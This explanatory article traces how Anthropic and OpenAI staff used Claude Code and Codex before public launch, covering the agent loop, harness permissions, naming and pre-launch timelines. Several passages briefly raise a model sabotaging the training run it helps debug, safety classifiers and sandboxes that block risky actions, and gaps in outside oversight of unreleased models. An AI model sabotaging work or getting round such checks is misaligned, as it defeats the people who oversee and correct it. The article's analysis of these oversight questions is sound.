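# Claude Code and OpenAI Codex as staff coding agents before public launch

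## What are Claude Code and Codex, and what counts as use before launch?

Claude Code and Codex are AI programming products. Each connects a language model to a programmer's files and command line. The model, called a coding agent when it works this way, reads code, changes it, runs it and checks the results, repeating these steps until it has finished the task. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Claude Code on 24 February 2025. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released a small terminal program called Codex CLI on 16 April 2025 and a larger cloud product called Codex on 16 May.

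Engineers at both companies used these products for their own work before the public could. The software industry calls this dogfooding, which means a company using its own unfinished product, partly to find its faults. People who study AI policy tend to use a broader term, internal deployment, for any real work that a developer's staff do with an AI system, whether or not outsiders can use it too. The broader term fits this history better because, even after the products launched, staff received new models before everyone else, inside tools that anyone could install.

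### How a coding agent fixes a bug

OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the launch post for the cloud product, includes screenshots of a small fix to a "/diff" command that had been failing on filenames with special characters. An agent might fix a bug like that as follows.

An engineer types a request to fix it. The software around the model adds standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note on the working directory, and sends the whole text to the model. The model can only return text, and here it returns a request to run the project's tests. The software runs them, appends the output, including the error from one failing test, and sends everything back. The model then returns, in turn, a request to search for the function named in the error, a request to open the file, and an edit that puts quotation marks around the filename. The software runs the tests again at the model's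 request. Suppose one still fails because a filename that contains a quotation mark breaks the new code. The software adds that error to the text, the model returns a second edit, and the tests pass. The model then returns a message about what it changed. Since the message contains no request for a tool, the loop stops.

The order of steps follows an example in Anthropic's documentation, *How Claude Code works*. Codex uses the same mechanism, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail. Codex sends the model the entire conversation at every step, so if each step adds about *k* words, *n* steps send roughly *kn*²/2 words in all. OpenAI's servers can reuse their earlier computation on the unchanged beginning of the conversation, which keeps the total computation closer to proportional to *n*.

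A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and a model can take in only so much text at once. When the conversation grows too long, both products replace it with a summary. Anthropic warns users that detailed instructions from early in a session may be lost, so an engineer who typed "leave the live database alone" three hours ago can't rely on the model still having that instruction. Anthropic advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file.

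### Model and harness

Everything in this account apart from the model is the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, permissions and context. The quality of the edit depends mostly on the model, but the harness determines which files the edit can reach and whether a person sees it first. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness waits for the user's approval before every file edit and shell command. In auto mode, a classifier screens most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. Codex has a sandbox that limits access to files and the network, but Bolin notes that it covers only the command-running tool that Codex supplies. Tools that users connect from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

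The model and the harness are easy to separate. A Claude Code user can switch to another Claude model mid-session with one command, and in September 2026 OpenAI (2026) began offering outside developers a "managed Codex harness" for building their own agents. Still, each company develops its models and its harness to fit each other. OpenAI trained the model behind the first cloud Codex to run tests repeatedly until they passed, which is of little use unless the harness lets the model run them. In Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a podcast interview from May 2025, Boris Cherny, the engineer who created Claude Code, said that Anthropic can train a new behaviour into the model, build it into the harness, or leave it to other programs that the user combines with Claude Code.

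### The names

OpenAI has used the name Codex for both models and harnesses, which causes much confusion. OpenAI (2021) presented the original Codex as a descendant of GPT-3 that turned plain English into code. That model powered GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. OpenAI deprecated the Codex models in March 2023 and revived the name two years later. Visual Studio Magazine's *Mapping OpenAI's Full AI Suite After Codex CLI Debut* (2025) noted that the old and new products shared only the name.

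Codex CLI, the April 2025 product, is an open-source harness that runs in a terminal on the user's own machine. At first it worked with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. Willison (2025), a software developer who keeps dated notes on AI releases, thought it looked like OpenAI's version of Claude Code. The Codex released on 16 May 2025 runs each task in its own isolated container on a remote server, and each task takes between 1 and 30 minutes. It used codex-1, a version of o3 that OpenAI had optimised for software engineering. On the same day OpenAI released a smaller model for Codex CLI called codex-mini, and Willison counted four OpenAI products called Codex.

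OpenAI then released models with a version number before "Codex", beginning with GPT-5-Codex in September 2025, when Willison (2025) suggested treating Codex as a brand name for the whole family. GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex followed. The "-Codex" suffix has since fallen out of use. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) for July list plain GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 models for use in Codex, and OpenAI (2026) added GPT-6.1 Sol in the autumn. "Codex" on its own now usually means the harness and the apps built on it.

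Anthropic's names are simpler. Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model, although the model has changed often. Claude Code launched with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By August 2025 the product page listed Claude Opus 4.1, and in December Cherny was using Opus 4.5. The only confusing name is "Claude 3.6", which Anthropic never used for a release. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (Willison, 2025) explains that Anthropic skipped the number because users had already given that nickname to the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

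### Unreleased tools and unreleased models

Orosz (2025) reports in *How Claude Code is built* that Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024, built a series of prototypes on "Claude 3.6", and had a version ready for wider staff use in November. Cherny told Latent Space that the experiments used Anthropic's public API, the same one outside developers pay to use. So in late 2024 Anthropic's staff had an unreleased tool built around a public model, and a capable outsider could have built something similar.

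Cherny arrived a month before the October update, so the first prototypes presumably ran on the previous version. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code on the same day, so some staff may have been using the two together in the last weeks before launch. Neither point changes the conclusion about the autumn.

By mid-2025 the arrangement had reversed. Customers had the same harness as staff, but not the newest models. *How Anthropic teams use Claude Code*, a collection of staff interviews, reported that the API Knowledge team's copy of Claude Code "automatically uses the latest research model snapshots", meaning saved states of models still in development. This was the team's main way of noticing how a new model behaved. Yet Anthropic's product page that summer, *Your code's new collaborator*, described Opus 4.1 as "the same model our researchers and engineers use". Both statements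 can be true if staff used the public model as well as newer ones, but a customer who read only the product page would have wrongly concluded that staff and customers had the same models.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes a similar practice, in which staff worked with early versions of that model before its release. In spring 2025, OpenAI's cloud tool and codex-1 were both unreleased, but codex-1 was a version of o3, which outsiders could already use.

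An unreleased harness can do harm. For example, a faulty permission check might let a model delete the wrong directory. But if the model inside is public, its developer has finished testing it and normally published a system card, which reports its tests and safeguards, and many outsiders have been looking for its faults. An unreleased model has not had that outside scrutiny. An early version, saved partway through training or testing, may not have gone through all of the developer's own tests either, and staff discover some of what it can do by giving it work.

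GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, was the first model that OpenAI classed as High capability for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards they trigger. For the public release, OpenAI added automated monitoring, reserved advanced cyber functions for trusted users, and routed some suspicious requests to an older model. Staff had started working with early versions before any of this was public, and OpenAI did not say in the post which of these measures had applied to them.

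Staff also use their agents for unusually sensitive work. OpenAI's researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for GPT-5.3-Codex itself. A mistake there could carry over into the finished model, as could sabotage if a model ever attempted it.

A model that only staff can use presents much less risk of deliberate misuse than one sold to the public, because employees are few and identifiable, and criminals cannot sign up for a staff account. The model could still make errors or behave badly, though, and outsiders cannot check for this without access to it.

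Cisco, Temporal, Superhuman and Kodiak tried Codex before its release as outside testers, so the pre-launch users were not all staff. Both products first appeared as research previews, which the companies labelled as early releases. OpenAI opened its preview to some paying customers before others, and ChatGPT Plus subscribers waited until 3 June 2025. The simplest rule is to date a launch from the first day ordinary customers could get access, and to count only real work as use, leaving out benchmark runs and safety tests.

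### What the evidence can show

Nearly everything on record about staff use comes from the two companies or from people who worked for them. Company posts are reliable for names, dates and availability, which customers could check at the time, but much less reliable on benefits. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, said the tool was already "indispensable for our team" while inviting developers to try it. Collections of staff stories have the same drawback, and the companies chose the stories. OpenAI based its collection, *How OpenAI uses Codex*, on interviews and internal usage data. Such documents are often most useful for details they mention in passing, such as the research snapshots at Anthropic.

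Interviews give the order of events and people's reasons, but they rely on memory. In *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, Cherny dated the review for Claude Code's outside release only to "December or November 2024". That interview, Orosz's early history and the Latent Space episode all rely heavily on Cherny, so their agreement should count for little more than one person's account. For OpenAI, the nearest equivalent is Latent Space's *ChatGPT Codex*, an interview with two members of the Codex team.

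Calvin French-Owen, who worked on Codex, wrote an essay about OpenAI after leaving the company in 2025. Willison (2025), in *Reflections on OpenAI*, found it full of detail about the company's culture that had not appeared elsewhere. Entrepreneur's *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* highlighted the late nights and weekends behind the seven-week Codex project, which a launch post would be unlikely to dwell on. French-Owen no longer had to please OpenAI, but he was describing his own achievement and had spent little more than a year there.

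Press reports mostly repeat what staff say. DevClass' *Anthropic previews Claude Code* quoted an Anthropic engineer who called the tool "super popular internally". Lichtenberg (2026), in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'*, reported for Fortune Cherny's claim that he had written no code by hand for eight months. This is consistent with his own statement the previous December, recorded by Willison (2025), that Claude Code and Opus 4.5 had written every line of a month's work.

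Outside evaluators, such as the research non-profit METR, are better placed to test claims about speed or ability because they can run their own experiments and have no coding tool to sell. But they work mainly with released models, or with whatever a developer agrees to show them, so they rarely see how staff use unreleased models.

The main events, with the source for each, are these:

| Date | Event | Source |
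|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Cherny joins Anthropic and starts building prototypes | Orosz |
| October 2024 | Anthropic updates Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which users nickname "Claude 3.6" | Willison |
| November 2024 | Anthropic's engineers get a version of Claude Code for daily work | Orosz |
| November or December 2024 | Anthropic holds its review for an outside launch | *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny* |
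| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Code as a research preview, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI releases Codex CLI | OpenAI |
| 16 May 2025 | OpenAI releases the cloud agent Codex, with codex-1 | OpenAI |
| Mid-2025 | Anthropic reports staff use of research snapshots in Claude Code | Anthropic |
| 15 September 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5-Codex | Willison |
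| December 2025 | Cherny credits Claude Code with all of the past month's code | Willison |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex and discloses staff use of early versions | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Fortune reports that Cherny has written no code by hand for eight months | Lichtenberg |
| 31 July 2026 | OpenAI announces that GPT-5.6 models will replace GPT-5.4 in Codex | OpenAI |
| 10 September 2026 | OpenAI offers the Codex harness to developers as a managed service | OpenAI |
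| Autumn 2026 | OpenAI brings GPT-6.1 Sol to Codex | OpenAI |

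## How did Claude Code become a staff tool at Anthropic?

Boris Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024, after several years as an engineer at Meta, and went to a small group called Labs. Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* (2026), a write-up of a talk he gave at the start-up campus, places the group between product and model development. Its members built prototypes to learn which model abilities could become products, and which products would provide information for improving the models. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Cherny told Casey Newton that the team was tiny. He built Claude Code, one colleague built MCP (a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data), another built Skills, and two more built the desktop app.

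Claude Code was only partly an accident, though Cherny usually describes it as one and Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) calls it a side project. Cherny told Newton that Anthropic already thought any product it built should involve coding, because such a product would help it train better coding models and study safety. But nobody asked him to write a terminal program. Other companies' coding assistants ran inside code editors at the time, and by Cherny's account no one at Anthropic expected theirs to be any different.

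### Clide

Anthropic's engineers had an unreleased coding tool called Clide before Claude Code. Cherny learned of it when he submitted his first pull request, which he had written by hand. Adam Wolff, the colleague helping him settle in, rejected the pull request and told him to use Clide instead.

In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Building Claude Code with Boris Cherny* (2026), a podcast interview, Cherny described Clide as "super janky" research code. It was written in Python, took about 40 seconds to start and did not work as an agent. After spending half a day learning which options to set, he gave it a description of the task, and it produced a working pull request. He had given a slightly different account in October 2025, in the interview behind Every's *How to Use Claude Code Like the People Who Built It* (2025), where he recalled a five-minute wait and a mistake that he had to fix himself.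 Clide impressed him because the only AI coding help he had used before was autocomplete.

Cherny did not say how many colleagues used Clide, though Wolff evidently expected a new engineer to use it. So Anthropic's engineers had been giving work to an unreleased coding tool for some time before they started using Claude Code in the months before February 2025.

### A command line for the model

Cherny's own program began as a way to learn Anthropic's public API. He wanted to avoid building a user interface, so he wrote a chat program that ran in the terminal. It sent the model what he typed and printed the reply. He told Platformer that it took a couple of days to write.

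Next, Cherny gave the model a tool to see what it would do with it. The tool ran commands in bash, a command language that many programmers use to control their computers. According to Traces' *Summary* of his interview on Y Combinator's Light Cone podcast, he copied the tool from the documentation. He then asked the model what music he was listening to, and it wrote a few lines of AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling Mac programs, to get the answer from his music player. Cherny didn't know AppleScript and says he would not have thought of writing code to answer the question. He then added a second tool, for editing files, and with both tools the model could work as a coding agent.

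Cherny's earlier accounts put the events in a different order. In May 2025 he told Latent Space that he first used the program to comment on his music and describe what was on his video player, and only later, "at some point", gave it the terminal and the ability to code. *How Claude Code is built*, from September 2025, also puts the AppleScript stage first, and says that the idea of going further came from a conversation with Cat Wu, a colleague who was studying how AI agents use computers. Wu does not appear in this part of the 2026 retellings, in which the model starts using bash on its own and Cherny concludes that "the model just wants to use tools".

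The 2025 version is probably more accurate because it is closer to the events, and Wu was present for both interviews and could have corrected it. The two versions may still agree on the technical facts, since a Mac can run AppleScript from the command line. Cherny could have had a bash tool from the start, used it for small tricks, and added file editing after talking to Wu. But the later version omits a colleague's contribution and credits more of the discovery to the model.

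The early program was also much weaker than its reputation now suggests. In a December 2025 post that Willison reproduced, Cherny recalled that a year earlier Claude had worked for only seconds or minutes at a time and had struggled to write bash commands without escaping errors, which are mistakes in marking characters such as quotation marks as plain text. WorkOS, a software company that sponsored one of his interviews, reports that Claude Code at first wrote perhaps 10 to 20% of his code, even though he used it every day.

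### The first users

Cherny posted a recording of the music demonstration in Slack, Anthropic's internal chat, and got two reactions. The program in the recording could name a song, which few engineers needed. The tool that later spread through the company could edit their code, and Cherny also recalled that a chart of its daily users there was "vertical, like, for days".

Claude Code spread first to people who could see it in use. Cherny told Platformer that the earliest users sat around him, followed by "the next layer of the onion". Traces reports that teammates were coding with it two days after the prototype. To his surprise, the core team began using it daily, and he then opened it to all of Anthropic's engineers and researchers. The version for wider staff use followed in November, and *How Claude Code is built* reports that half of the engineers were using it within five days. They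 didn't have to pay for it, as outside customers would.

Sid Bidasaria joined Anthropic that month, came across the early version, liked it and began working on it with Cherny, who had been its only developer. Cherny told The Pragmatic Engineer that he had put his changes to the first internal versions directly into the main codebase without review, and stopped doing so once the tool had users.

Wu used Claude Code before she joined its team. She was analysing a lot of data, and the tool made it easy for her to build small visual dashboards. She sent Cherny a stream of feedback while he was looking for a product manager, and he told his manager that he wanted her. Neither gave Latent Space a date for her move, but Wu said it came after the tool had spread among the researchers and the company needed people to support it. She named the original team as "Boris, Sid. And Ben". Ben may be Ben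 Mann, the Anthropic co-founder who started Labs and hired Cherny.

Anthropic kept the team this small on purpose. Cherny said that the company puts as few people as it can on a new product and waits for signs of demand before adding more. Here the demand came entirely from staff, who were unusually good at judging a coding tool and unusually forgiving of a rough one. Their enthusiasm was therefore a better guide to what programmers would want than to what other people would want.

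### When did it start?

Most accounts put the first prototype in September 2024 or soon after. The exception is *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, a listener's notes on an episode of Lenny's Podcast, which date it to "Summer 2024" under the name "Claud CLI". The notes also say that after joining, Cherny spent a month on prototypes and a month on post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes a model's behaviour) before he built what became Claude Code. If those two months began in September, he would have started building it in November.

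September is better supported, because *How Claude Code is built* and Platformer both report that Cherny joined that month, and he built the prototype after he joined. However, Cherny himself was vague when he told The Pragmatic Engineer about the rejected pull request, dating it to "September 2024, August, something like that". Summer also lasts until about 22 September by the calendar, so the notes may be imprecise rather than wrong. Every version depends on Cherny's memory. He told Platformer that he had donated the recording of the music demonstration to a computer museum. If the file has a date, it would be better evidence than the interviews.

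Anthropic probably released Claude Code to its staff in November 2024. That date comes from an article for which Gergely Orosz interviewed Cherny, Bidasaria and Wu, and it fits Bidasaria's arrival. Six months after the article was published, Cherny gave an earlier date in an interview with The Pragmatic Engineer, "September 2024, the first internal release". In the same interview he also misdated Claude Code's general availability, placing it in February 2025, when the research preview came out, instead of May. By September he probably meant the first copies he gave to people nearby. If so, most of Anthropic's engineers had Claude Code for about three months before launch, and the few who sat near Cherny had it for up to five.

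### Dropping the index

The largest pre-launch design change that Cherny has described was to how the model finds the relevant files in a codebase, since a large codebase is too long for it to read whole.

Early versions used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Cherny chose because the research papers he was reading all seemed to recommend it. RAG requires an index, prepared in advance. A program cuts the code into pieces, and an embedding model converts each piece into a vector *v*, a list of numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When an engineer asks a question, the program converts it into a vector *q*, finds the pieces with the highest cosine similarity, (*q*·*v*)/(|*q*||*v*|), and adds them to the text it sends to the language model.

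In Cherny's version, the index was a small database on the engineer's machine, and an off-the-shelf embedding model from Voyage computed the vectors in the cloud. This worked fairly well, but the index went out of date as people worked. If an engineer had just written a new function, the index didn't contain it yet, so the model couldn't find it.

The other problem was security. An index is a second store of information about the code and needs its own access rules. Cherny worried about a rogue IT employee opening a colleague's index, and about hackers breaking into an outside provider. Anthropic regards its codebase as very sensitive and did not want to upload it to another company.

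The team tried having the model build an index by working through the code recursively. It also tried giving the model two ordinary search tools, glob and grep. Glob finds files whose names match a pattern, and grep finds every line that contains a given piece of text. If users can't log in, for example, the model might use grep to search for "login(", open one of the matching files, find that the function there calls another named "check_token", and search for that next. It chooses each search after reading the results of the previous one, as a programmer new to the code would.

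Cherny took the idea partly from Instagram, where he had worked. Instagram's editor feature for jumping to a function's definition was often broken, so engineers searched for the function's name followed by an opening parenthesis. The same method worked for the model.

He told Latent Space that plain search beat every alternative "by a lot". When the hosts asked which benchmark he meant, he said the judgement was mostly "internal vibes", with some internal benchmarks as well. So the claim about quality rests largely on the impressions of a few engineers working in codebases they knew. The other two reasons are stronger because they don't depend on measurement. Grep reads the current files, and there is no second store of data for anyone to steal. Plain search still doesn't keep the code on the laptop, because the program sends the model whatever files it opens. For Anthropic's staff, that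 meant sending them to their own employer's API.

Search is slower than using the index and costs more each time because it adds steps to the loop. Anthropic's engineers noticed the delay but didn't pay for the searches. They might have been more willing to put up with the index if they had.

The team made a similar choice about memory. It considered elaborate systems for storing what the model had learned about a project but settled on a plain text file that Claude Code loads automatically.

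### A bot for the feedback channel

An engineer called Jeremy built a bot on a very early version of Claude Code. The bot read a feedback channel on Slack, passed the complaints to Claude Code and automatically opened pull requests with proposed fixes, though it did not fix everything. When Latent Space's hosts suggested a success rate between 10% and 50%, Cherny said he no longer remembered the number, only that it was "surprisingly high". He had not believed in this way of working until the bot convinced him.

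This is weak evidence of how good the fixes were, since a pull request is only a proposal and Cherny did not say how many were accepted. But it does show a use he had not planned for. He had designed the prototype for a person typing requests and reading replies, whereas Jeremy treated it as a component that other software could call. By spring 2025 Claude Code had a non-interactive mode, which takes one instruction from a script and runs without further input. Cherny has not said that the bot led to this mode, but he described the whole product to Latent Space as a Unix utility, a small program that users combine with others.

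### Why it ran on the engineer's own machine

*How Claude Code is built* says that the team chose to run Claude Code locally because that was simplest. The team could instead have used a container, a sealed-off environment with its own copy of the files, or a remote server. Cherny told Latent Space that he would ideally run all code in a container, but that setting one up is a lot of work and most people won't do it. Staff could install the local version and start using it in the directory where they were already working.

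Running on the engineer's machine also let the model read files that the engineer had just changed and not yet shared, run the project's tests with the software already installed, and use the same command-line programs as the engineer. Wu told Every that Claude Code can do whatever an engineer can do at the terminal. The music demonstration depended on this local access, because a remote server would have had no music player to query.

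The same access meant that a bad command could delete an engineer's files, and some of Anthropic's safety staff objected at first to letting a model run bash commands at all. The team responded by having the program ask the user before it did anything risky.

The Claude Code team wrote as little code as it could and left most of the work to the model. It chose the programming language TypeScript and the interface toolkit React because Claude was already good at both. After debating whether to keep the tool for its own staff, Anthropic released it as a research preview on 24 February 2025. It was still a terminal program that ran on the user's own machine.

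## How did OpenAI build and use Codex before May 2025?

OpenAI decided to build a coding agent before it had settled on a design, whereas nobody at Anthropic had asked Cherny for the terminal program that became Claude Code. OpenAI's staff experimented with several kinds of software agent during 2024, and that autumn the company made an "autonomous software engineer" one of its main goals for 2025. Gergely Orosz's *How Codex is built* (2026), which draws on interviews with three people at OpenAI, traces the goal to the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, who believed that such an engineer should be working alongside OpenAI's teams.

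Calvin French-Owen, who joined OpenAI in May 2024, remembers much less planning. He posted his essay, *Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025), on 15 July 2025, about three weeks after he left. When he arrived and asked about the next quarter's roadmap, colleagues told him there wasn't one. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos* quotes his estimate that "~3-4 different Codex prototypes" were circulating before the company decided to push for a launch. The two accounts are compatible because French-Owen presumably asked about the roadmap some months before the goal existed, and the goal left small groups free to try their own designs.

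### The early prototypes

Thibault Sottiaux, the engineering lead for Codex, first built tools for researchers at OpenAI. In Cerebral Valley's *OpenAI's Codex Lets One Engineer Ship Like a Team of Ten*, a late 2025 interview, he says that around the end of 2024 he came to think the models were improving fast enough and that the hard part was putting them to use safely. He began working on prototypes and describes two that staff used.

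One tool ran in the terminal on OpenAI's o3 model and was not really an agent. It used rules of thumb to gather material from the codebase and put it all in the prompt, and the model had to solve the problem in a single reply. If the rules missed an important file, the model could not open it. About 50 people used the tool immediately after its internal release, and the number grew.

The other prototype was an agent that found its own files and worked in its own virtual sandbox. Sottiaux says it had hundreds of users in early 2025 but doesn't say how often they used it. French-Owen recalls that several internal coding tools were in use by February. OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 employees to more than 3,000 during his year there, so a few hundred users would have been a minority of the staff, though possibly a large share of the engineers.

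Anthropic had made a similar change when it dropped its search index. Engineers at both companies stopped selecting files in advance and let the model search for them itself.

Anyone at OpenAI who used the terminal tool with o3 before the model's release on 16 April 2025 (Fortune, 2025) was using an unreleased model in an unreleased tool. Early Claude Code was also unreleased when Cherny's colleagues used it, but it ran a public model. This difference depends on Sottiaux's memory of which model OpenAI's tool used, and he may have meant o3-mini, a smaller model that was already public.

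### A merger and a first release

OpenAI then combined the two approaches to "build one team and one agent", as Sottiaux put it. French-Owen also says two teams merged just before work began on the cloud product, and this was probably the same merger.

The merger can't have joined everyone, though. *How Codex is built* describes two teams, one building a cloud agent for long tasks and the other building Codex CLI for step-by-step work on the user's machine. After both products had launched, Alexander Embiricos, the product lead, still called them "distinct things" that OpenAI would bring closer together. Perhaps the merger united the people behind the prototypes and left Codex CLI with a separate team.

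Codex CLI came out first, on the same day as o3. Little is known about its history before then. Sottiaux doesn't say whether it grew out of his terminal tool, and neither he nor Embiricos says how long staff used it before its release.

The publication Every presents Codex CLI and the cloud agent as OpenAI's response to Claude Code. That may be true of the timing, since work on the cloud agent started about a month after Claude Code's launch, but the idea can't have been a response because OpenAI had set its goal months before that launch.

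### Seven weeks

French-Owen wrote that the team took seven weeks to get from the first line of code to the public launch on 16 May. Exactly seven weeks earlier was 28 March, but he was presumably rounding to the nearest week, so the first code dates from between 25 March and 1 April.

Entrepreneur reports that the team had eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two people in sales and marketing, and a project manager. That is 17 people, compared with the three Wu named as Claude Code's original team.

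The Codex team worked very long hours. Gizmodo's *An Engineer's Diary Reveals the Human Cost of Building OpenAI's Next Big Thing* quotes French-Owen on working until 11 or midnight most nights, getting up with a newborn at 5:30 and returning to the office at 7. He also worked most weekends. On the night before the launch, he and four colleagues stayed until 4 a.m. to deploy the large central program the launch depended on, and were back for the announcement at 8.

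The seven-week figure is the age of the product's code. The team already had o3, whose training was finished or nearly so, and lessons from prototypes that hundreds of colleagues had used. The figure is therefore a better measure of how quickly OpenAI could turn an idea into a product than of how long it took to learn to build a coding agent.

### What the team built

The cloud product works on code that the user keeps on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. For each task, Codex starts a container on OpenAI's servers and loads a copy of the project into it. A setup script installs any other software the project needs. At launch, the container had no internet access while the model worked. The model edits files, runs tests and saves its changes inside the container. It then writes a summary that cites lines of code and terminal output, so the user can check, for example, whether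 a test passed. The user can then ask for revisions, open a pull request on GitHub or copy the changes to their own machine.

Projects can include files called AGENTS.md with instructions for the model, such as how to run the tests or what style to follow. Each file applies to everything in its folder, including subfolders. If two files conflict, the one in the deeper folder takes precedence, and a direct request from the user overrides both. The standing instructions that OpenAI published at launch also require the model to run every check listed in these files, even after a change to the documentation alone.

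OpenAI made codex-1, the model for this product, by giving o3 more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grading system scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Hanson Wang, one of the researchers who trained codex-1, explained why this was needed in *OpenAI Codex Team*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview with him and Embiricos recorded after the launch. He said OpenAI's reasoning models had become better at programming competitions than almost anyone at the company, but they often wrote code that a professional engineer would not want to merge. The extra training included matching the style of existing code, testing it properly and describing pull requests clearly. Embiricos compared it to a talented graduate's first three years in a job.

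The researchers also needed realistic projects for the model to practise on. They considered the codebase of Embiricos's old start-up, which OpenAI had acquired, but it had no unit tests, so the model would have had no easy way to check its work. The team instead generated many practice environments, and it used the same container system for training and for customers. One of codex-1's standing instructions, "Only committed code will be evaluated", may be left over from training, since it sounds more like a rule for a graded exercise than advice for a customer's task.

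One of OpenAI's tests of codex-1 used a selection of real programming tasks from inside the company. This was evaluation rather than staff use, but it measured how well the model could do the kind of programming OpenAI's employees did.

The team also chose the project's code name, WHAM, to help agents find its code. It first checked how often the word already appeared in OpenAI's codebase. A search for "wham" led an agent almost straight to the right files, while a search for "agent" or "code" would have returned thousands of irrelevant lines.

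### What staff used it for

According to the launch post, OpenAI's engineers mostly gave Codex repetitive, clearly defined tasks, such as renaming things, writing tests and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). They also used it to start new features, fix bugs, draft documentation and investigate urgent faults while on call.

Wang described colleagues who arrived in the morning, made coffee, started a few tasks, and looked at the resulting pull requests after breakfast. The agent might get a change 80% of the way, and the engineer would finish it in an ordinary code editor. The heaviest users at OpenAI were producing more than ten pull requests a day. Embiricos used Codex to answer questions about the code that he would otherwise have asked an engineer. Since he and Wang were speaking after the launch, some of these habits may have been only days or weeks old. OpenAI's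 collection of staff stories includes an engineer who merged four pull requests during a day of meetings, but the collection is undated, so its stories are even harder to place in time.

At 1 a.m. on launch day, the Codex team had been trying for hours to fix a faulty animation. An engineer pasted a description of the bug into Codex and ran the same request four times. Three attempts failed and the fourth fixed it, so the animation made it into the release.

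Repeating a request helps because the model's answers vary. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.25, four attempts give a 68% chance. In practice the attempts are not fully independent, because the same model may misunderstand the same bug each time. Someone also has to pick out the attempt that worked, which is easy with an animation that either plays properly or doesn't, but much harder with a subtle database change.

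### What went wrong

Many people who tried the alpha, an early test version, did not find it very useful. The team had told them to use it however they wanted. The team found that OpenAI's own staff, when using similar internal tools, tried all sorts of tasks, often several times over, and kept whatever worked. It changed its introduction for new users to encourage them to run many tasks at once. Embiricos doesn't say who the disappointed testers were, but the comparison with staff suggests that many came from outside the company.

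Staff enthusiasm may not show how useful newcomers would find Codex. Unlike newcomers, OpenAI's employees had already had months to learn what such agents were good for, and they worked in a codebase that its owners were adapting to agents. Orosz, who writes about software engineering for a living, was also sceptical when he talked to the Codex team in October 2025, because handing long tasks to a machine in the cloud didn't appeal to him.

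A user might need 10 or 20 minutes to describe an hour's work in enough detail, and might not know exactly what they wanted. Wang advised asking Codex for a plan and correcting it before letting Codex start. Sometimes the model worked for half an hour and then replied that the job was too much and it didn't have enough time. The launch version didn't let users redirect an agent in the middle of a task. It also couldn't take images as input, which made it less useful for designing web pages. Sottiaux later called this version "very forward-looking" and said that the team "pivoted a bit" after releasing it.

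### How the two pre-launch periods compare

| Tool | When staff use began | Public release | Period of staff use before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | November 2024 for most engineers | 24 February 2025 | About three months |
| OpenAI's early prototypes | Early 2025 or slightly before | None in that form | Does not apply |
| Codex CLI | Unknown | 16 April 2025 | Unknown |
| Codex cloud agent | Some time after late March 2025 | 16 May 2025 | Less than seven weeks |

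OpenAI's staff had the cloud agent for less than seven weeks before launch, because those seven weeks include the time spent building a working version. If that took two or three weeks, staff had it for four or five. They had the nearly finished product for even less time, because the team was still fixing it the night before launch. Anthropic's engineers therefore used Claude Code before its launch for at least twice as long as OpenAI's used the cloud version of Codex, and probably closer to three times as long.

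The gap in experience with agents was smaller. Hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the sandboxed prototype in early 2025, so by 16 May some of them had probably been giving work to a coding agent for three months or more. Anthropic's staff also had an earlier tool, Clide, but it wasn't an agent.

Codex's early use inside OpenAI is much less well documented than Claude Code's early use by staff. For Claude Code, sources give the month of the wider staff release, an adoption figure for its first five days, and the names of several early users. Embiricos, Wang and Sottiaux give no starting date for the Codex alpha and no count of the employees who used it before launch. French-Owen's seven weeks narrow down when an OpenAI engineer first gave the new agent real work, but don't establish the exact date.

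The OpenAI accounts have the advantage of coming from several people, one of whom had left the company, while much of the Claude Code story comes from Cherny. For instance, Embiricos described a bug at 1 a.m. and French-Owen separately described a deployment at 4 a.m., and the two accounts fit together as parts of the same night.

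## What did the launch posts say about staff use, and what came out later?

Anthropic and OpenAI both mentioned staff use when they launched their coding agents, but only in a few sentences and without figures. The first figures appeared five to seven months later. In June 2026, more than fifteen months after launching Claude Code, Anthropic first published the share of its code that Claude had been writing before the launch.

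### Anthropic's post of 24 February 2025

Anthropic's launch post was mostly about its new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short passage on Claude Code. Anthropic wrote that the tool had become "indispensable for our team" in test-driven development (writing the tests first, then code that passes them), debugging complex issues, and large-scale refactoring. In all three, an agent can check its own work by running code. For example, it can run tests to see whether new code passes them, or whether reorganised code still does.

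Anthropic did not say whether "our team" meant the few people who built Claude Code, the engineering department or the whole company. If it meant only the builders, the claim is close to trivial.

The post also reported that in early testing Claude Code had completed tasks in one pass that would normally take 45 minutes or more by hand. It did not state how many such tasks there were, how often Claude Code failed, or who estimated the 45 minutes, and the claim would be true with only two successes.

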